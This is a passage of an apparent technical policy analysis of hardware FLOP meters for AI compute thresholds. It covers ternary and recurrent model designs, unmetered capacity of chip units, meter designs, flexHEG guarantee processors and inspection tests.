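*Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious ternary design. The researchers tried to remove matrix multiplication from attention too, but a model with ternary attention failed to learn. So they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which reads tokens in order and updates a running memory by multiplying numbers one pair at a time.

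The published training times show that matrix units must have done most of the work in training the largest model, which had 2.7 billion parameters. Training it on 100 billion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations by the usual rule. Eight H100s finished in about 173 hours, so each averaged 325 trillion FLOP/s. An H100's general-purpose cores peak at 67 trillion FLOP/s, or perhaps 134 trillion with packed 16-bit arithmetic. Even if those cores ran at their peak throughout, the matrix units must have done more than half of the work, and probably more than three-quarters. Zhu and colleagues' published algorithm also has two ordinary matrix products in its backward pass. "MatMul-free" therefore describes how the finished model can run, and a matrix-only meter would have recorded most of its training.

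The same reasoning applies to a newer family of ternary models that the Chinese group OpenBMB trained on Huawei's Ascend 910B. OpenBMB's model card, *BitCPM-CANN-3B*, reports 148 trillion FLOP/s per chip for ternary training and 155 trillion for ordinary training. The cube units must have done most of this arithmetic. If the vector units were that fast, the ratios estimated earlier for this chip would imply cube units about as fast as a B200's matrix units, and the 910B's are much slower. Ternary training was about 5% slower than ordinary training because the software also had to produce the ternary weights.

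*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of 4 trillion tokens, the largest ternary run among these models with a published token count. It also lists a separate 16-bit copy of the weights "used for training only". The table compares average scores, which are comparable only within a row because the tests differ between rows.

| Ternary model | Parameters | Score | Ordinary model's score |
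|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free LM (2024) | 2.7 billion | 49.9 | 50.7 (same size and data) |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025) | 2 billion | 54.2 | 55.2 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) |
| BitCPM-CANN (2026) | 8 billion | 77.8 | 81.3 (MiniCPM4, same size) |

Larger ternary models exist, but they are weaker evidence about training. DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) has 20 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion for each token, and its model card doesn't describe how DeepGrove trained it. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* lists Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model, as its starting point, so most of the training behind it was probably ordinary too.

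The fully MatMul-free approach has stayed at small scale. *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model* (2025) cut the approach's training time by 9.9%, in an experiment that used only one H100 and 15 billion tokens. Weak evidence also suggests that ternary weights work less well in recurrent models. In *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), a ternary transformer caught up with its full-precision version after more training, while the recurrent models didn't. Those models had only about 60,000 parameters, and the transformers kept 11% to 22% of theirs in full precision, which may explain the difference.

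New hardware could make ternary arithmetic more attractive. Zhu and colleagues programmed a reconfigurable chip with a circuit for ternary sums and measured its power draw at about 13 watts. They used the chip only to generate text, not to train a model, but an accelerator for ternary training could follow the same design. A meter attached only to that accelerator's multipliers would miss the ternary sums, so it would need to count additions too.

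### Additions and bit shifts

Some networks avoid multiplication by measuring distance. AdderNet, an image-recognition network from 2020, subtracts each weight from its input and adds up the sizes of the differences. For inputs 3, 1 and 2 and weights 2, 1 and 4, the sizes are 1, 0 and 2, for a distance of 3. A small distance means the input closely matches the pattern in the weights. The AdderNet paper reports 74.9% accuracy for a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a standard image test, about a percentage point below the ordinary version.

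A matrix unit can't calculate these distances, because it can only multiply and add. The calculation has to run on the general-purpose cores, which need at least two instructions for each pair of numbers instead of one multiply-add. On an H100, it would be about 30 times slower than an ordinary matrix product. A meter that covers only the matrix units wouldn't count this work, but few developers of large models could accept the delay.

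Other networks use weights that are powers of two. Multiplying a whole number by 4 shifts its binary digits two places to the left, so 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 10100, or 20. With inputs 5 and 3 and weights 4 and −2, a chip would shift both inputs and subtract, giving 20 − 6 = 14. *HaShiFlex* (2025) credits an earlier method, DeepShift, with showing that such networks can be trained from scratch. On a GPU, shifting and adding takes two instructions, while a matrix unit handles powers of two like any other numbers, so the savings come from special chips that leave out the multipliers.

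Much of the recent work applies only to running trained models. *Shift-Accumulate Attention* (2026) stores some of attention's inputs in a code related to powers of two, so the chip can calculate attention scores with shifts. The method matched an 8-bit integer format in storage and text-prediction quality, but saves nothing during training.

Training can avoid multiplication completely. Zhu and colleagues cite a method by Kosson and colleagues that replaces all multiplications and divisions in training with piecewise linear approximations. The method resembles the earlier trick of adding two numbers' bit patterns as integers. Each approximate product needs an integer addition, and the H100 has half as many integer cores as 32-bit floating-point cores. Training this way would therefore also be at least 30 times slower than training on the matrix units.

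### Table lookups

A chip can also look up an approximate answer in a table. Suppose the weights are 4 and 5, and most pairs of inputs are close to either (1, 2) or (3, 0). The software calculates the results for these two pairs in advance: 4 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 14 and 4 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 12. When the input is (1.1, 1.9), the chip finds that (1, 2) is closer and reads 14 from the table, instead of doing two multiplications and an addition to get the exact answer, 13.9.

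Table lookups are unlikely to compete with the matrix units on current GPUs. An H100 multiprocessor has 32 load/store units, and its matrix units perform 4,096 operations per cycle. If each load/store unit read one entry per cycle, every lookup would have to replace 128 operations to keep up, or the products of about 64 pairs of numbers. A short list of typical inputs can't represent 64 numbers at a time very accurately. The chip must also find the closest entry in the list and add up the lookup results.

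According to *LL-ViT* (2025), LUT-NN and similar methods use tables mainly to speed up models after training. Other networks are built from small tables or logic gates and learn the tables' contents during training. These networks fit reconfigurable chips well but are a long way from replacing large language models.

### Mamba's scan

Mamba, a language-model design from 2023, had a better chance of moving training off the matrix units, because it was competitive with transformers and its central step didn't use them. That step is a recurrence. Each new state is the previous state multiplied by a decay factor, plus the new input. With a decay factor of 0.5 and inputs of 4, 2, 6 and 2, the states are:

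- 4
- 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4
- 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8
- 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6

Taking these steps in order would leave most of a GPU idle, so a parallel scan groups them. The first two inputs together produce a state of 4. The last two, from a starting state of zero, would produce 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5. The chip can compute both at once, then apply two steps of decay to the first result and add the second, which gives 0.25 × 4 + 5 = 6.

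Mamba's scan ran on the general-purpose cores. *Mamba* (2023) notes that memory speed limits most operations other than matrix multiplication, so its developers combined several steps into one kernel to avoid moving the states to and from memory. *Campaign Diagrams* (2026) finds that the uncombined version is limited by memory bandwidth for most of its running time.

A matrix-only meter would still have missed less than 1% of the arithmetic in Mamba's 2.8-billion-parameter model, even though the model does not use attention. It has 64 layers with 5,120 channels each, and every channel keeps 16 state values. At about seven operations per value, the scan takes roughly 37 million operations per token in the forward pass. The matrix products in the rest of the model take about 5.6 billion.

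### Why Mamba-2 returned to matrix products

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, redesigned the recurrence to run mostly on matrix units. Their starting point was that every state is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. In the example, the fourth state is 0.125 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 6. Writing the weights for all four states as rows of a grid turns the whole recurrence into one matrix product:

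| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| State 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

For a long text, the full grid would be enormous. Mamba-2 therefore divides the text into chunks, calculates each chunk with matrix products, and passes only the final state from one chunk to the next. With chunks of two inputs, the second chunk alone gives 6 and 5. The first chunk's final state of 4 adds 2 and 1 to these, giving the correct states of 8 and 6. Only the handover between chunks is still a scan. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* explains that chunking makes the sequence for that scan about 100 times shorter. The sample code does this step as a matrix product too, because that was easier to write.

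The new method was two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and allowed a state at least eight times as large. Its developers attribute this to the speed gap between matrix and ordinary arithmetic, citing ratios of about 16 on the A100 and 15 on the H100. A developer trying to evade a meter by avoiding matrix multiplication would face the same gap.

The ratios also explain why the first Mamba kept its state small. On an H100 at peak rates, its scan would take about a tenth as long as the model's matrix products with 16 state values per channel, and about three-quarters as long with 128. A developer who accepted that delay would still move only about 5% of the model's arithmetic off the matrix units.

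Dao and Gu gave up some flexibility for this speed. Mamba-2 uses one decay factor for a whole group of state values, where Mamba could use different ones, and they acknowledge that this may make the layer slightly less expressive. A 2.7-billion-parameter version trained on 300 billion tokens still beat Pythia-6.9B, an ordinary transformer more than twice its size trained on the same text collection.

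Model designs have continued to shift toward matrix units. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the state update into a matrix multiplication during text generation as well. It does up to four times as much arithmetic per token as Mamba-2 in about the same time, because the extra arithmetic runs while the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer.

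Lahoti and colleagues also list large models from Nvidia, Tencent and others that combine attention with Mamba-2 or similar layers. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS is probably the best example of their scale. Tencent reports 56 billion active parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, which gives about 5.4 × 10^24 operations, more than half the EU threshold. Very large training runs have therefore used recurrent layers, but in a form that suits matrix units.

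This history is good evidence about developers who want speed, but weaker evidence about one who wants a low meter reading. That developer would still have to give up the speed that Mamba's designers changed their model to gain.

### What counts as one operation?

Counting only the additions a ternary model needs gives a much lower total than counting its operations as ordinary matrix multiplication. An ordinary weighted sum over 1,000 inputs takes about 2,000 operations. If a third of the weights are zero, the ternary version needs only about 670 additions. Training normally takes 6 operations per parameter per token, four of which use the weights. Applying the same reduction to only those four lowers the total to about 3.3, so a run could be 1.8 times as large before it crossed the same threshold. If the inputs are 8-bit integers, as in BitNet's forward pass, a literal reading of the EU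 definition would exclude those additions too, while California's would include them.

On today's GPUs the problem is mostly theoretical, because the matrix units carry out the multiplications anyway and a meter would count them. It would matter in practice on a chip with dedicated circuits for ternary sums. The simplest fix is to count each ternary weight, including each zero, as the multiply-add it replaces. Zhu and colleagues do this when they compare their models with transformers, although they note that the ternary operations use fewer resources.

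Recurrent layers have a similar problem. The four-step example takes three multiply-adds (6 operations) as a recurrence. Computing the same answer as a product with the full grid takes 16 multiply-adds (32 operations), including multiplications by zero. Chunking keeps the difference much smaller in a real model, and the layer is a small part of the total, so a meter can count whatever operations the chip performs.

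Table lookups are harder to count because they perform no arithmetic, so a FLOP meter would record nothing for them. If a table approximates an ordinary layer, a regulator could count the operations in that layer instead. But a network that learned its tables directly has no original layer to count, so the regulator would have no obvious number to use.

Thresholds use operations as a rough guide to capability, and so far ternary models haven't changed that relationship much. OpenBMB's comparison is the most useful because it pairs each ternary model with an ordinary one of the same size. The three larger ternary models have average scores that are 96% to 97% of their ordinary counterparts'. If ternary operations are counted as multiply-adds, the count therefore slightly overstates the model's capability, which is safer for a regulator than understating it.

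Differences in data and training methods can easily outweigh the effect of ternary weights, so they may explain why BitNet looks more efficient. BitNet came within about a point of Qwen2.5 1.5B using roughly 30% as many operations, counted the usual way. SmolLM2, an ordinary model, used more than twice as many operations as BitNet and averaged only 48.7.

Ternary models could still overtake ordinary ones at larger scales. Zhu and colleagues project that their design will match transformers at about 10^23 operations and do better beyond that. That projection extends a trend to about 60 times the compute of their largest run, and OpenBMB's results don't support it. OpenBMB's 8-billion-parameter model kept a slightly smaller share of its ordinary counterpart's score than the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models did. But OpenBMB's models use a different design, so their results don't rule the projection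 out. If the projection is correct, a threshold set for ordinary transformers would be too high for these models, even if the meter counted every operation correctly.

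## How completely must a meter cover the hardware?

A meter can leave out an execution unit if that unit could never do enough arithmetic to matter. Whether it could depends on the number of chips as much as on the unit's speed. In 100 days, the general-purpose cores in a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform nearly three times as many operations as the EU threshold, so a meter for that cluster would have to cover those cores.

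### A capacity test

A unit's unmetered capacity is the amount of arithmetic it could do in a given period without the meter recording it:

unmetered capacity = peak throughput × utilization × number of chips × time.

A meter could leave some units uncounted if their combined capacity stays well below the compute threshold. A limit of 10% of the threshold seems reasonable, since the European Commission already accepts an error of 30%, and padding and other small errors will take up part of that allowance.

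Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each unit averages 50% of its peak. For the general-purpose cores, the capacity is

67 trillion × 0.5 × 100,000 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 operations.

The table applies the formula to other hardware in the same cluster. The rate for the special-function units assumes 16 results per cycle in each of the H100's 132 multiprocessors, at 1.83 GHz.

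| Hardware | Peak per H100, trillions per second | Capacity over 100 days | Multiple of 10^25 (EU) | Multiple of 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 989 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 43 | 4.3 |
| General-purpose cores, packed 16-bit | 134 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| General-purpose cores, 32-bit | 67 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| General-purpose cores, 64-bit | 33.5 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
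| Host CPUs | 29 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Special-function units | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Switch chips inside the servers | 0.2 | 8.6 × 10^22 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A meter that covered only the matrix units and the 32-bit cores could miss 1.4 × 10^25 operations, because the 64-bit cores can multiply 16-bit numbers exactly. The 64-bit cores are easy to overlook because ordinary training leaves them idle.

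The special-function units pass the 10% test for California's threshold but fail it for the EU's. Leaving them out would probably do no harm if the meter counts the general-purpose cores, because each product computed with logarithms also takes two instructions on those cores. The texture units could in theory do about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but they can only blend values with weights from a fixed pattern. The test should therefore apply only to arithmetic that training could use.

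The worst case is above 50% utilization. Hanindhito and John ran large matrix products on an H100's 32-bit cores at about 95% of their peak, which would nearly double the figure based on 50% utilization for those cores.

A developer with 100,000 H100s could openly pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations on the matrix units in less than three days, so unmetered capacity would matter little if the developer was willing to report the run. It would matter much more under an agreement that required the cluster to stay idle or run only small jobs, because a matrix-only meter could read close to zero during a training run nearly three times the size of the threshold.

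Capacity grows in proportion to both the number of chips and the time, as the next table shows for 50% utilization.

| H100s | Days | 32-bit general-purpose cores | Special-function units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 8.7 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 100,000 | 365 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

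With 1,000 chips, a matrix-only meter would pass the 10% test for both California's threshold and the EU's. With 100,000 chips running for a year, the 32-bit cores alone could exceed California's threshold. With a million chips, even the special-function units could exceed the EU's.

Chip designers can't know how many chips a customer will connect, so they need a limit on uncounted throughput for each chip. The 5% share of matrix peak suggested earlier is too loose for large fleets. On an H100, 5% is about 49 trillion FLOP/s, and 100,000 chips with an uncounted unit that fast could perform 2.1 × 10^25 uncounted operations in 100 days. To keep that total below 10^24, the uncounted units on each chip could have no more than about 0.23% of the matrix peak. A 5% limit would keep it below 10^24 only for fleets of up to about 4,700 H100s over the same period. New chips should therefore have counters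 on every unit that could do a meaningful share of the training, and the 5% limit should apply only to small installations of existing chips.

### How the US export rule adds up a chip's units

The US export rule on AI chips already scores hardware by adding up its arithmetic capacity. The score is total processing performance (TPP), which the regulation, as published in the Federal Register (2025), defines as

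TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates in trillions per second, each counted as two operations. Bit length is the width of the widest number that goes into the multiplication. The rule uses the highest rate the manufacturer advertises without sparse mode. If a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest score counts.

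An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the width halves, so the TPP stays the same. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rule, kept this definition when it introduced case-by-case review for exporting some chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China.

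For a chip with n processing units, the total is TPP1 + TPP2 + … + TPPn. A literal reading of this sum could include the H100's 32-bit cores, which would add 67 × 32, or 2,144. But the technical note doesn't define a processing unit, and its instruction to use the highest-scoring bit length could also mean counting only the matrix units' score.

The narrower reading seems to have prevailed for Nvidia's H20. By the figures in trade reports, its matrix units score 148 × 16, or 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 for data center chips of its density. Counting its general-purpose cores would add 44 × 32, or 1,408, and the total of 3,776 would have brought the chip under the rule. Nvidia nonetheless sold H20s in China without individual licenses until April 2025. A coverage rule that left "processing unit" undefined could likewise end up covering only the matrix units.

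A meter rule could still borrow from TPP, whose definition depends on multiply-accumulates, whatever a company calls the circuit that performs them. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, exporters must also calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, so they can't avoid the rule by mounting several weaker chips on one circuit board. License applicants must add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in an item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A meter rule needs the same provision for accelerators built from several smaller chips.

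The weighting by bit length doesn't suit a compute threshold, because the Commission counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 64-bit one. Dividing TPP by the bit length removes the weighting. For the H100's 32-bit cores, dividing the TPP of 2,144 by 32 gives the 67 trillion FLOP/s used in the capacity formula. The technical file for each chip could list a TPP for every unit and mark which units the meter covers.

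Advertised rates are a weaker basis for a coverage rule than for an export rule. Manufacturers like to advertise fast matrix units, but they would have a reason to understate the speed of a unit they wanted to leave uncounted. CSET's *A Growing Yard* notes that manufacturers don't often report trillions of operations per second for CPUs, so an inspector may have to calculate or measure the rate.

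### Four ways to build the meter

The designs below differ in where they take the measurement. All of them miss arithmetic on other chips, such as host CPUs.

| Design | What it could miss | What it would overcount | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter on every arithmetic pipeline | Units the designer left out | Padding and inactive threads | Most changes to the chip |
| Matrix counter plus a fixed charge for everything else | Units faster than the charge assumes | Every hour in which the other units do little | Least new hardware, plus a secure clock |
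| Counter where the chip issues instructions | Units with their own controllers | Inactive threads, unless it checks for them | Fewer counters, plus a table of instructions for each chip |
| Whole-chip signals such as energy | Small amounts of work within the margin of error | Any work that uses energy | Little change to the chip, but careful calibration |

Counting at every pipeline is the most direct method. An H100 has 528 sub-partitions, so counting matrix, 32-bit, 64-bit, integer and special-function work separately would take up to 2,640 counters. The counts would also show which kind of unit did the work, helping an auditor tell a scientific simulation from a training run.

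The fixed charge is the ceiling calculated earlier for partial rerouting, 2.4 × 10^17 operations per H100 for every hour it runs. That is tolerable for a small cluster, but 100,000 H100s would be charged 5.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, almost six times the EU threshold of 10^25, even if they did no arithmetic. About 17,300 H100s would reach the threshold in the same period from the charge alone.

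A better version would count operations only for cycles in which the general-purpose cores are busy. Nvidia's monitoring software already reports how active these cores are, so the hardware can evidently detect this. Each busy cycle on an H100 multiprocessor would count as 256 operations, or 512 if the meter couldn't rule out packed arithmetic. The meter would then count nothing for an idle chip, but it would still count some operations for the cores' ordinary work during an efficient training run.

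A meter placed where instructions are issued would look up each instruction in a table and add its number of operations. On the H100, an ordinary multiply-add for 32 threads would add 64 operations, and a packed one would add 128. A matrix instruction that four groups of threads issue together should count once, not four times. An instruction missing from the table would add nothing, so the safe default is to count unknown instructions at the highest rate. Units with their own controllers, such as the B200's matrix units and the SparseCores on Google's TPUs, are harder to meter this way.

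An energy meter covers every circuit on the chip, including any that the manufacturer hasn't documented. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that inspectors could convert energy use into an approximate number of FLOP. But an operation on the general-purpose cores takes roughly 14 times as much energy as one on the matrix units, so the estimate could be off by about that factor. An energy meter therefore works better as a check on another meter.

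For new chips, the best combination is probably a counter on every pipeline and an independent energy measurement. For existing chips, a matrix counter that also adds busy cycles to the measured total would need the fewest changes. It might need only new firmware if manufacturers could protect the existing counters well enough.

### The guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put the meter inside a larger system that also checks what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne propose two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer, simple enough for outsiders to audit, that collects measurements and checks them against agreed rules. The secure enclosure protects the guarantee processor and the accelerator from tampering.

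In the most developed version, the guarantee processor works through an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The interlock might be part of the chip or a modified network card. The system could draw on memory contents, the programs sent to the chip, network traffic, performance counters and power readings. Because it controls everything that goes in and out, it requires less information about the accelerator's internal design.

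Petrie and Aarne also describe how a cluster could add up the FLOP used to produce a particular model. Each interlock starts a session with its counter at zero and keeps a list of the highest count it has received for each of the other accelerators. When it sends data, it attaches the whole list, and the receiving interlock updates its own list with any higher counts.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would include A's operations and reach 3,000, and A would then add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, A lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes.

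This approach tracks the arithmetic that could have influenced one model and leaves out unrelated jobs, which a meter on a single chip can't do. To stop developers from bringing in results from another run as "outside data", the interlock could require an auditor to approve that data or delay it.

But the scheme assumes that each interlock already has an accurate log of its accelerator's FLOP. Petrie and Aarne suggest producing this log by reading performance counters, scanning program code, or estimating FLOP from power use. They don't say which execution units the log must cover. If each local log left out the general-purpose cores, the cluster's total would leave them out too, however carefully the interlocks combined the logs.

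Scanning code also cannot determine the number of operations before a program runs if the program contains loops whose length depends on the data. Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious proposal avoids this by having the software declare each step as it happens, such as a matrix product of a given size. The guarantee processor would check the declarations by recomputing randomly chosen parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving this processor about as much computing power as one multiprocessor, which is less than 1% of a Blackwell chip's computing power.

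Declarations could make unit coverage much less important. A matrix product would count the same whether it ran on matrix units or general-purpose cores. It would also count only once when a library built it from nine lower-precision products, and ternary weights wouldn't reduce the count. The remaining danger is programs that the developer doesn't declare, which the interlock would have to detect as they enter the accelerator. A hardware counter would provide a second check.

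The amount of data is a challenge too. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, or 1 gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000. The guarantee processors would have to summarize this data as it arrives. Petrie and Aarne consider this kind of logging the most valuable advance in checking guarantees, but say it still needs significant research.

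### How close the technology is

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. It puts secure on-chip FLOP metering under "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections are already deployable. A flexHEG prototype exists, according to Petrie and Aarne, but it relies on high-resolution power measurements.

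Ansari compares three ways to build a meter:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which tracks a usage allowance. An attacker would have many blocks to defeat, but no single enclosure protects them.
- One guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
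- Existing performance counters with added protection. This is the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined attacker, because the counters were built for debugging and firmware can reach them.

The review recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. That division fits the coverage problem fairly well, because a cooperative company can tell a regulator which units its counters include, but parties to a treaty would have to check this themselves.

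The taxonomy rates FLOP metering as a single mechanism, without separate ratings for partial and full coverage. Full coverage should add relatively little difficulty, because most of the unsolved problems are in protecting the count and its path through the chip, and even a matrix-only meter needs both protected.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If work began in January 2027, deployment would reach that level between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into the chip, including the time for older accelerators to become obsolete at the frontier. They wanted flexHEG systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Built-in hardware will almost certainly miss that date, so early systems will have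 to rely on firmware or added components.

This delay makes design mistakes hard to correct. If a manufacturer left the 64-bit cores out of a meter, every chip of that generation would have the gap for as long as it stayed in use. A firmware update could correct a wrong number in an instruction table, but it couldn't add a missing counter.

### Testing what the meter covers

An inspector can test coverage by running the same known calculation on each unit and comparing the readings. The earlier example of passing 4,096 tokens through an 8,192 × 8,192 layer takes 549,755,813,888 operations. Repeating it 100,000 times gives about 5.5 × 10^16 operations, which should take an H100 a little over a minute on its matrix units and about 14 minutes on its 32-bit cores. The meter should record nearly the same total both times.

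The ratio of the reading to the true count can also show what has gone wrong. These results are invented, but each error has a known cause in existing counters or chips.

| Test | Reading ÷ true count | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit product on the matrix units | 1.02 | Padding with zeros, which is acceptable |
| 8-bit integer product on the matrix units | 0 | The meter counts only floating-point formats |
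| 32-bit product on the general-purpose cores | 1.00 | Correct coverage |
| Packed 16-bit product on the same cores | 0.50 | The meter counts a packed instruction as an ordinary one |
| 64-bit product on the 64-bit cores | 0 | No counter on those cores |
| 16-bit product on a B200's matrix units | 2.00 | The meter adds the control unit's count to the multipliers' |

The tests must confirm which unit does the arithmetic. Nvidia's libraries can change the number format or method used for a matrix multiplication, so test programs should use low-level instructions for a specific unit. Running time provides a simple check, since a large 16-bit matrix multiplication that runs at 500 trillion FLOP/s is too fast for an H100's general-purpose cores.

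An inspector should test each unit alone, then run two kinds of work at once and check that the total is the sum of both, because some monitoring tools take turns sampling different units. The inspector should also run tests with some of the threads switched off, at different clock speeds, and with the power cut partway through. A sensible standard would be stricter about undercounting than overcounting, because the reading has to serve as an upper limit. For example, it might allow a reading up to 1% too low or 10% too high on large matrices.

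A manufacturer or owner who knew the test programs could rig the meter to work correctly only when it detected them. Testing with random matrix sizes and ordinary training jobs with known totals would make this harder. Inspectors should also choose the chips themselves from working data centers, since a sample from the manufacturer might not match what customers received.

The sample size depends on how many altered chips would matter. If 1% of a large cluster had disabled meters, a random sample of about 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But 1% of the 100,000-chip cluster is 1,000 H100s, whose matrix units could perform 4.3 × 10^24 operations in 100 days at 50% utilization. Keeping unmetered operations below 10^24 would mean being able to detect as few as about 230 altered chips, which would require a sample of about 1,300 for the same 95% chance.

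These tests can't find a unit that the inspectors don't know about. To find one, inspectors need the chip's design documents, and they could compare a few chips with the documents under a microscope. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest physically scanning randomly selected chips to check the guarantee processor. Energy readings would help too, because an unknown unit doing large amounts of arithmetic would still draw power. Inspectors should repeat the coverage tests after any firmware update that could change what the meter counts.

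### Objections to full coverage

Based on the available figures, thousands of counters would probably take up little space on the chip, although chip makers may object that they would take up too much. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. If each of the 2,640 pipeline counters were as large as one of those blocks, the counters would take up about 0.13% of the chip. They should be much smaller, because they don't need the blocks' circuits for checking digital signatures.

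Ansari cautions that 40,000 transistors is a tight budget for a security block with defenses against attacks that exploit its power use or timing. But a meter needs those defenses mainly in the part that stores and signs the total. Engineering and testing are likely to be the larger expense. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and up to 20% with high-level political support.

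A more serious objection is that detailed counts reveal some of a developer's training methods. The split between 4-bit and 16-bit work would show which number formats it uses, and the number of exponentials could suggest how much attention its model contains. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push competitors to develop AI faster. They also cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave US agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls and failed partly because of public concern about privacy.

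A meter that covers every unit doesn't have to publish its detailed counts. It could add them up inside the secure enclosure and release only a signed total or a statement that the total is below the limit. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping detailed logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and opening them only after an incident. Counting more units would then reveal nothing more to an auditor in routine use. The detailed records would still exist, though, and military users in particular may not trust the enclosure to protect them.

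Chip designers also have secrets to protect, and they would have to disclose which units their chips contain and how fast those units are, but datasheets already give most of the important rates. The meter's circuits could be open for inspection while the rest of the design stayed confidential. But an inspector would need to know about any undocumented unit that could do enough arithmetic to affect whether a threshold is crossed.

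False alarms are the main drawback of counting the general-purpose cores, because graphics and scientific programs use them heavily. But few scientific users would come close to a threshold. A center with 1,000 H100s running 64-bit simulations all year at 50% utilization would record about 5 × 10^23 operations, or 5% of the EU threshold of 10^25. It would need about 19,000 H100s to reach the threshold. A center that large could afford to keep records, and a high 64-bit count would be evidence of scientific work.

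Individual gamers are even further from 10^25 operations. An RTX 4090 running at half its general-purpose peak all year would perform about 1.3 × 10^21, so reaching 10^25 in a year would take more than 7,000 cards. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming GPUs from monitoring to protect privacy. That makes sense for single cards, but a warehouse full of them should not be exempt.

Software can help sort the remaining cases. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power and memory traffic. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the method on deliberately disguised workloads. Even with honest users, a 5% error rate would mean about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs, so a classifier's result should lead to further inquiry rather than a penalty.

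The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the meter does next. If the meter only reports a total, a mistake creates some paperwork for the owner, but if it stops the chip at a limit, a mistake could interrupt a weather forecast or halt a training run across thousands of chips. Automatic limits should therefore be introduced only after operators have compared the meters with their own records for some time.
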